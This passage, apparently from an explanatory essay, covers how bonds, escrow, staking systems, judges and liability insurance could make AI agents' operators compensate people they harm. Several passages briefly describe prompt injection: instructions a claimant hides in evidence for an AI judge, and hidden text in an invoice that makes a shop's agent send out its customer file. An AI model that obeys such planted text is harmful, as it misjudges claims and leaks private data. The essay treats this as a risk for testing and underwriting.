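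Even where checking is easy, a badly designed penalty can encourage guessing. In *SYLVA* (2026), a design for markets of AI agents, the system checks numerical answers against a set tolerance. A right answer earns an AI agent 1 point and a wrong one costs it 0.6. If declining to answer also cost 0.6, it would always do better to guess. *SYLVA* gives it 0.08 points for declining, so it should answer only if it thinks it has at least a 42.5% chance of being right:

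p − 0.6(1 − p) ≥ 0.08, so p ≥ 0.68/1.6 = 42.5%.

A bond for the shop's AI agent should likewise cost the owner nothing when the agent stops to ask her.

### Human and AI judges

For everything else, somebody has to judge. The simplest arrangement is in *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), another draft standard for Ethereum. A client puts the price of a job in escrow, a provider submits the work, and a single evaluator accepts or rejects it. The evaluator's decision can't be appealed, and the core design doesn't require the provider to post a bond.

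A dishonest provider can exploit this by acting as its own evaluator under a second name. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion explains that it can submit nothing, approve its own work and collect the escrow, leaving a record that looks normal. The contract can require two different blockchain addresses, but another contributor notes that it can't verify that they belong to different people. That contributor suggests drawing the evaluator at random from a pool of people who have staked money. This helps as long as most of the pool is honest, but a provider that controls 30 of the pool's 100 places would still judge its own work 30% of the time.

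Another option, from the *ERC-8004* discussion, is to release the escrow after a fixed time unless the buyer objects. This avoids paying a judge when nothing is wrong, but it would work badly for the shop's customers, who may not learn of a leak for months.

A human judge costs too much for a $10 exchange, so several proposals use AI judges. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-8033, in which a council of AI systems stakes money on its answers. Each system commits to an answer before seeing the others', so it can't copy them. Contributors to *ERC-8210* have drafted a common format for verdicts. Their example combines two companies' language models and a program that scans code. An assessor can answer "uncertain". Each verdict names the claim it belongs to, so nobody can reuse an old approval for a new claim.

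AI judges would be fast and cheap, but several judges may make the same mistake if they run on similar models. A claimant could also hide instructions to the judge in the evidence, just as an attacker can hijack an AI agent with a fake invoice. For small purchases, an AI verdict with a right of appeal to a person seems a sensible compromise, but an AI verdict alone shouldn't be enough to make someone lose $100,000.

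Judges of either kind need evidence about who was at fault. Contributors to *ERC-8210* admit that the blockchain record often can't separate a provider's mistake from an infrastructure failure. Fault is even harder to establish when AI agents rely on each other's work. Suppose one provider supplies bad data and a second uses it to produce a bad report. Under the approach in the *ERC-8183* discussion, the client needs separate cover against each provider, and claims first against the second even though the first caused the problem.

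New systems also have trouble finding judges. Providers won't lock up money until there are credible judges, and judges won't join until there are paid cases to decide. One proposal for *ERC-8210* is to start with a selected group of judges, who each stake at least five times the largest claim they may decide. A judge would have to lock up $500,000 to hear the case of the $100,000 leak, which most competent arbitrators couldn't or wouldn't do.

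### What is actually running

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is the best-known blockchain registry for AI agents. It has three parts, covering identity, reputation and validation. The identity part gives each agent a number and a public description, and the reputation part stores clients' ratings.

The validation part of ERC-8004 is closest to what a bond needs. An AI agent's owner asks a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator replies with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might be a trusted judge, or a group that re-runs the job with its own money at stake. It might also check a cryptographic proof of which model produced an output, or use special hardware that proves which code ran. The standard leaves any forfeiture to the validator's own system, so even a complete ERC-8004 wouldn't itself take money from a provider whose work failed.

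*What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, reports that the developers have pulled back the validation part to rework it (Singh, 2026).

| System | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004, identity and reputation | Public registration and ratings | Live since January 2026, now on more than 20 networks |
| ERC-8004, validation | Independent checks of work | Outside the official deployment as of September 2026 |
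| ERC-8183 | Escrow with one evaluator | Draft, but already in use on several blockchains |
| ERC-8210 | A provider's own collateral and a claims process | Draft; editors had not yet merged the specification in July 2026 |
| Forfeiture of an evaluator's stake under ERC-8183 | A penalty for bad judging | On a test network, where the money has no value, since April 2026 |
| AgentChain | Collateral behind checkable computations | Running, according to its developer |
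| Moonbeam's guarantee | A provider's deposit that pays the client | Not deployed as of September 2026 |

Moonbeam also reports that some services built on ERC-8183 already require bonds from providers, but doesn't name them. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the developer of a project called AgentBond says it makes providers post a bond from their own wallets and sends forfeited money to the client. These systems protect clients, but none offers a shop owner a bond that would pay customers after a leak.

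It is unclear how much real business these systems support. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registrations under ERC-8004 on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Moonbeam cites a report of 12 requests to resolve a dispute among 96,475 registered AI agents on one ledger. It seems likelier that most of these agents do nothing, or that clients don't bother to complain, than that the agents rarely fail. Moonbeam concludes that people skip optional checks, so a guarantee should make checking a condition of payment.

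### Fake identities

Anyone can create as many blockchain addresses as they like, so one person can pose as many independent people, which is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues found that inventing or ruining a reputation under ERC-8004 typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains they studied. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base as coordinated fakes. Without those reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated AI agents on Base had no valid feedback.

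These figures undermine Xu's proposal that AI agents without assets should pledge their reputation as collateral. A reputation that costs five cents to make is worth very little as security, and even a genuine one can't compensate a victim.

Charging for each identity is more promising. *AgentCity* (2026) suggests that every identity lock up 10% of the value of the job it wants to join, so that an attacker with ten identities has to lock up the full value. *AgentValve* (2026) limits how much money can flow through the connections between participants. A thousand fakes that vouch only for one another would gain little, because they would share the same few links to honest traders. But an attacker can trade through honest participants and leave bad reviews, which uses up the capacity of those participants' connections and makes it harder for them to do business.

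### Operators who walk away

An operator can also build a real reputation, steal from a client and start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice. A better reputation brings in more business, so the operator has more to lose by cheating, but it also persuades clients to hand over larger sums, which increases the amount the operator can steal.

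Suppose clients entrust an amount v to the operator, which can steal a share θ of it or earn a fee f on each dollar. The operator stakes a share k of v, tying up that money costs a on each dollar, and starting again under a new name costs R. In the short run, stealing pays if

(θ − f − k(1 − a))v > R.

Suppose an operator handles $10,000 and could steal all of it. It earns a 5% fee ($500) and can start again for $500. If tying up money costs it 1%, it needs a stake of about $9,100 to make stealing less profitable than acting honestly. That stake costs an honest operator about $91 of its fee each time. If a good reputation brings in future profits worth $4,000, a stake of about $5,050 is enough. Reputation and stakes can therefore partly replace each other, provided the reputation is genuine and slow to rebuild.

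The example assumes the system always catches a thief and takes the whole stake. *AgentCity* assumes it catches about 80% of cheats and takes a third of what they staked. The stake then has to be about 3.8 times the gain from cheating, so a provider that could steal Andy's $10 would have to lock up about $38 to earn a $2 fee. Taking the whole stake would cut that to about $12.40. Partial forfeiture lets a provider that makes an honest mistake keep two-thirds of its stake, but it requires every honest provider to lock up three times as much.

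Singh points out that an operator under ERC-8004 can sell a good identity, with its ratings attached, instead of abandoning it. The buyer can then use the previous owner's reputation to commit a single theft. Clients should treat an identity as new when its owner changes.

The obvious remedy is to tie each identity to somebody a court can find. The shop doesn't need this remedy because its customers already know who owns it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an AI agent's identity should record its operator, its model or software version, and what its wallet may do. Many supporters of open blockchain markets would object because they want AI agents to trade without anybody's permission.

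### Burning forfeited money

The designs that Moonbeam criticises in the ERC-8183 discussion would destroy, or "burn", a forfeited bond. This makes more sense when anyone can create a new identity for free. If the bond went to the claimant instead, an operator that expects a real claim could first file a false one under a second name and get its own bond back.

Burning a forfeited bond instead of paying it to the client also removes one incentive to reject good work. ERC-8183 lets a client evaluate its own job, so a client can already get its money back by rejecting good work, and it would gain even more if it also received the bond. AgentBond tries to deal with bad evaluators by using several reviewers in a dispute, which helps only if the reviewers are different people.

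Paying the victim is still better when the judge is independent and the claimant can prove their identity and their loss. The shop's customers could probably prove both with bank statements and old orders. An anonymous market would have to identify the people it pays, and it might as well identify the operators who post the bonds too.

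## Liability insurance for AI agents

Liability insurance can compensate people who never signed up to it, unlike most staking systems for AI agents. For example, a shop owner would pay an insurer a premium, and if her AI agent leaked her customer file, the insurer would compensate her customers up to the policy limit.

An insurer can promise more than the owner could put up as a bond, because it pools many customers' losses and few customers claim at once. Suppose it covers 10,000 shops, each with a 0.3% chance of a $100,000 leak this month. About 30 shops will have a leak, and charging every shop $300 raises the $3 million needed to cover them. The insurer would charge somewhat more to cover its costs.

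Insurance also weakens an owner's reason to take precautions, because she loses less when something goes wrong. Insurers call this moral hazard. A surety would take her $20,000 after a leak, but an insurer normally can't make her repay it. The $400 precaution saves her only $140 in expected losses if she is uninsured, and nothing if she has full insurance at a fixed price.

### Keeping an insured owner careful

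One remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder must pay. With a $10,000 deductible, the precaution saves the owner 0.7% of $10,000, or $70. Even if the deductible took everything she has, the precaution would save her only $140. Deductibles work better for companies that can afford to lose a few million dollars.

An insurer can do more by adjusting the premium. A fair premium would be $1,000 without the precaution and $300 with it, so an insurer that could see her settings could offer her a $700 discount for taking the $400 precaution. Real discounts tend to be smaller. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts them at up to about 40% for nuclear plants with good safety reports and up to 25% for companies with excellent computer security. A 25% discount on a $1,000 premium would save her only $250, so she would still skip the precaution.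 A 40% discount would save her $400, so she would just break even.

Any such discount depends on an audit. The insurer could check that file export is off before issuing the policy, but the owner might switch it back on for the January sales. It would be better for the provider's software to report the setting every day, so that the premium rises soon after she changes it.

Insurers also raise prices after a claim, a practice called experience rating. But they learn little from a single shop's record. If half of all owners are careful, a year without a leak raises the chance that an owner is careful only from 50% to 52%. A provider with 10,000 shops would have about 30 leaks a month if every owner were careful and 100 if none were, so its insurer could tell the difference within weeks.

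An insurer that can't see whether the owner takes precautions can still discourage excessive delegation by charging for each job. At $1,000 a job, she would insure the email, which is worth $2,000 to her, and not have the agent reorder stock or write birthday offers. This rules out a little too much, since reordering is worth its risk if she takes precautions.

### Excluding reckless conduct

Insurers generally refuse to cover harm that the policyholder intended, and they could refuse to cover recklessness too. Suppose an owner who has only $20,000 silences her AI agent's alerts, and her customers lose $100,000 as a result. If her policy excludes reckless conduct, the customers can collect at most $20,000 from her. The exclusion punishes her, but it also leaves her customers with at least $80,000 in uncompensated losses.

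It also gives the insurer a reason to call a careless owner reckless, because a finding of recklessness would save it up to $100,000. Hindsight would make the accusation easier to believe.

A better rule would make the insurer pay the customers and then recover what it can from the owner. She could still lose her $20,000, so she has the same reason to be careful, but her customers receive the full amount. British motor insurance works similarly. The insurer generally has to pay people whom a driver injures even if the driver broke the policy's terms, and it can then pursue the driver for the money. Other policyholders bear whatever it can't recover, which seems reasonable because the rule protects strangers. Punitive damages are different because they exist to punish, and some American states, including California, don't let insurers pay them.

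### What insurers cover in late 2026

Many businesses have some cover for AI agents by accident. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that general, professional and cyber policies absorbed losses from AI because they didn't exclude them. Insurers call this "silent AI". According to Trout and colleagues, it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Policyholders can't rely on it, though, because silent wording could leave claims in dispute, as Rosanes (2026) reported in September in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

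Insurers have started to remove this cover. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The product liability exclusion, set out in *Exclusion* (Insurance Services Office, 2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. A second removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A third removes both kinds of cover from a general liability policy. The forms define generative AI as any trained model that can create "content or responses", so they probably apply to every AI agent built on a language model. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers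 ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

Some insurers go further. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes an "absolute" exclusion the insurer Berkley wrote for policies covering directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. In *AI and Policy Wordings*, Hopkins (2026) showed a forum of Lloyd's of London insurers a specimen with the same core wording. The specimen excludes claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", including claims over promises made by a chatbot. Under such a clause, Air Canada would have had no cover for its chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares. A business that never used AI could also be left without cover for failing to spot a fraudster's AI-written email.

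A few firms now sell policies written for AI. Armilla (2026), which issues policies on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation, and its policies cover autonomous AI agents. Trout and colleagues found standalone policies with limits of up to $50 million. That is more than enough for a shop, but it would cover only 5% of the losses from a $1 billion accident at a hospital.

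Even these policies can leave coverage open to dispute. Armilla and the insurer Chaucer sell a pair of policies in which Chaucer covers security breaches and Armilla covers harm from an AI agent's actions "where no cyber event has occurred". If the shop's AI agent attached the customer file to the wrong email, Armilla would presumably pay. If hidden text in an invoice made the agent send the file, Chaucer probably would. An owner who bought only one of the policies would probably be covered for only one of these leaks. Many liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is running, so the owner would need to keep paying for some months after her AI agent had stopped.

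Insurers also attach conditions. Hopkins suggests asking applicants who will check the AI's output and what training its users will get. Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

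Trout and colleagues also want underwriters to ask about the "rule of two", under which an AI agent should have no more than two of three powers: reading material from strangers, seeing private data, and sending messages or making important changes. The shop's AI agent has all three even under the owner's careful record, since it reads incoming email, sees customers' orders and writes replies. An insurer might ask the owner to approve every reply, or to let the agent draft answers without access to the orders.

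### The plan for a larger market

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that insurers could provide billions of dollars of cover per company by 2030 if they cooperate. Its contributors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead author works for AIUC, which would profit from a market for such cover.

Trout and colleagues report mixed evidence on reliability. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly quadrupled while their index of usage rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. They warn that the data are noisy, and part of the incident index counts news reports, which miss many failures. The worst losses also seem to be growing. Air Canada owed a customer a few hundred dollars, whereas a solar company in Minnesota has sued Google, saying that false AI-generated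 claims lost it tens of millions in contracts.

They worry most about many policyholders having losses at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on. If leaks at the 10,000 careful shops in the earlier example are unrelated, an insurer with $5 million can pay every claim in almost any month. But suppose the shops share a model that has a 0.6% chance each month of developing a fault that causes leaks at half of them. The average is still 30 leaks a month, but 5,000 now happen together about once every 14 years and cost $500 million, so the insurer needs a hundred times as much money to cover the same average loss.

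Trout and colleagues point out that most companies building on these models keep a backup model from another developer. A backup helps when a model stops working, but it can't recall a file the model has already sent. Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. Such an exclusion would leave the shop owner uninsured against the fault she has least control over. It is also hard to apply, because someone has to work out whether the model or the provider's software caused the leak.

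The report sets out eight parts of a working market.

| Part | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Insurers pool reports of failures and near misses in a common format |
| Research on correlated losses | Specialists model what happens if a shared model or cloud service fails, and develop ways to contain it |
| Standards | Auditors test AI agents against detailed requirements that keep up with the technology |
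| Contracts | Insurers agree on definitions, exclusions and what counts as one loss |
| Choosing whom to insure | Underwriters test the system and question the people running it |
| Pricing | Premiums reflect test results, safeguards and how much the AI agent does |
| Monitoring | Testing continues after the sale, eventually with data from model developers |
| Incidents and claims | Experts stop the damage, find the cause and share what they learn |

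How an insurance contract defines an event can greatly change what the insurer pays. Suppose a provider has $25 million of cover for each event and pays the first $100,000 of each itself. A faulty update then causes leaks at 500 shops, costing $100,000 each. The insurer pays $25 million if the update counts as one event, but nothing if each leak counts as a separate event.

The report's pricing formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and the amount of use, adjusts the result for the system, the sector and correlated losses, and divides by one minus the profit margin. The careful shop's expected loss is $300. If the insurer adds half for correlated losses and wants a 20% margin, the premium is $300 × 1.5 / 0.8, or about $563. Without the precaution, it would be $1,875. The adjustments widen the dollar gap between the two owners, which strengthens the reason to be careful.

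Anaesthesia is the report's best precedent for pooling data. From the 1980s, American researchers studied insurers' closed malpractice claims to find out what was killing patients, and insurers gave discounts of 15–25% to doctors who adopted safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment probably explains some of the fall. AI agents' failures would be harder to learn from, because a patient's death is obvious, whereas an agent can produce wrong answers for weeks without anyone noticing.

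### Insuring with little data

Insurers can't reward safe behaviour if they don't know what it is. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risks adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. Experience with cyber insurance may not help much. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters. Competition makes the problem worse because insurers can win customers from stricter rivals by asking fewer questions.

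Trout and colleagues reply that insurers needn't wait for years of claims, because they can test an AI agent directly. An insurer could give the shop's AI agent a fake customer file and send it a thousand invoices designed to trick it. Past claims involve models that companies have since replaced, so insurers can learn more about the model in use by testing it.

They also point to nuclear power, where insurers had very few accidents to study. The insurers estimated one serious incident every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. But the insurers had engineers inspecting the plants, and a reactor changes far less from month to month than an AI agent does.

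The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. During the ransomware attacks of 2020, the gap between the best and worst insurers' claims, as a share of premiums, widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Trout and colleagues think better monitoring explains part of this. The gap could also have widened because some insurers picked safer customers, which lowers those insurers' claims without making anyone safer.

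The reply is fairly convincing for leaks and mistaken orders, which happen often enough to show up in tests, but much less convincing for a one-in-a-million disaster, which a thousand tests would almost certainly miss.

### Who should have to buy insurance

If insurance is voluntary, the people who most need it have the least reason to buy it. The shop owner won't pay a $1,000 premium to avoid an expected loss of $200. A law could require principals to buy insurance, as drivers must, or require providers to buy it, which would be closer to the rules for nuclear plants.

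Compulsory motor insurance shows that a system covering millions of people can work, though it has gaps. Roughly one American driver in seven has no insurance. Required amounts can also be low. California requires only $30,000 of cover for each person injured, whereas Britain requires unlimited cover for injuries. American road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century, and Trout and colleagues attribute part of the fall to crash tests that insurers funded. But those tests were voluntary, and seat belts and better roads also saved many lives, so the fall is weak evidence that compulsory insurance makes roads safer.

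The US nuclear scheme, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, covers far fewer companies and much larger losses. Trout and colleagues describe three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the reactor operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government is the backstop for the rest. The operators share the bill for their layer and pay only after an accident, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The scheme's largest test so far was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million and never reached the operators' layer.

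| | Principals must insure | Providers must insure |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that everyone has cover | Hard, with millions of users | Easier, with far fewer companies |
| What the insurer can learn | Little from one shop's record | A good deal from thousands of shops |
| Whose care the premium rewards | The person who decides what the AI agent can reach | The company that builds the filters and default settings |
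| Main weakness | People go without, or buy the minimum | One bad update can exhaust the policy, and users may be careless at the provider's expense |

For households and small shops, it makes more sense to require the provider to buy the insurance. The provider can include the premium in its price and, as with a bond, recover a fixed sum from careless owners. A large company that builds its own AI agents should buy its own cover, because it makes the decisions that a provider otherwise would. Somebody who runs an AI agent on a free model at home has no provider to insure them, and requiring these users to buy insurance would probably be as hard to enforce as motor insurance.

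A provider's policy still can't cover the losses from a fault that hits most of the market. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme for such losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Trout and colleagues would add a fund through which the leading developers insure one another. This would give the developers a reason to watch each other, but it would spread the cost among very few companies. If the three largest had to cover a $13 billion layer, each would owe more than $4 billion, possibly just as customers were leaving all three.
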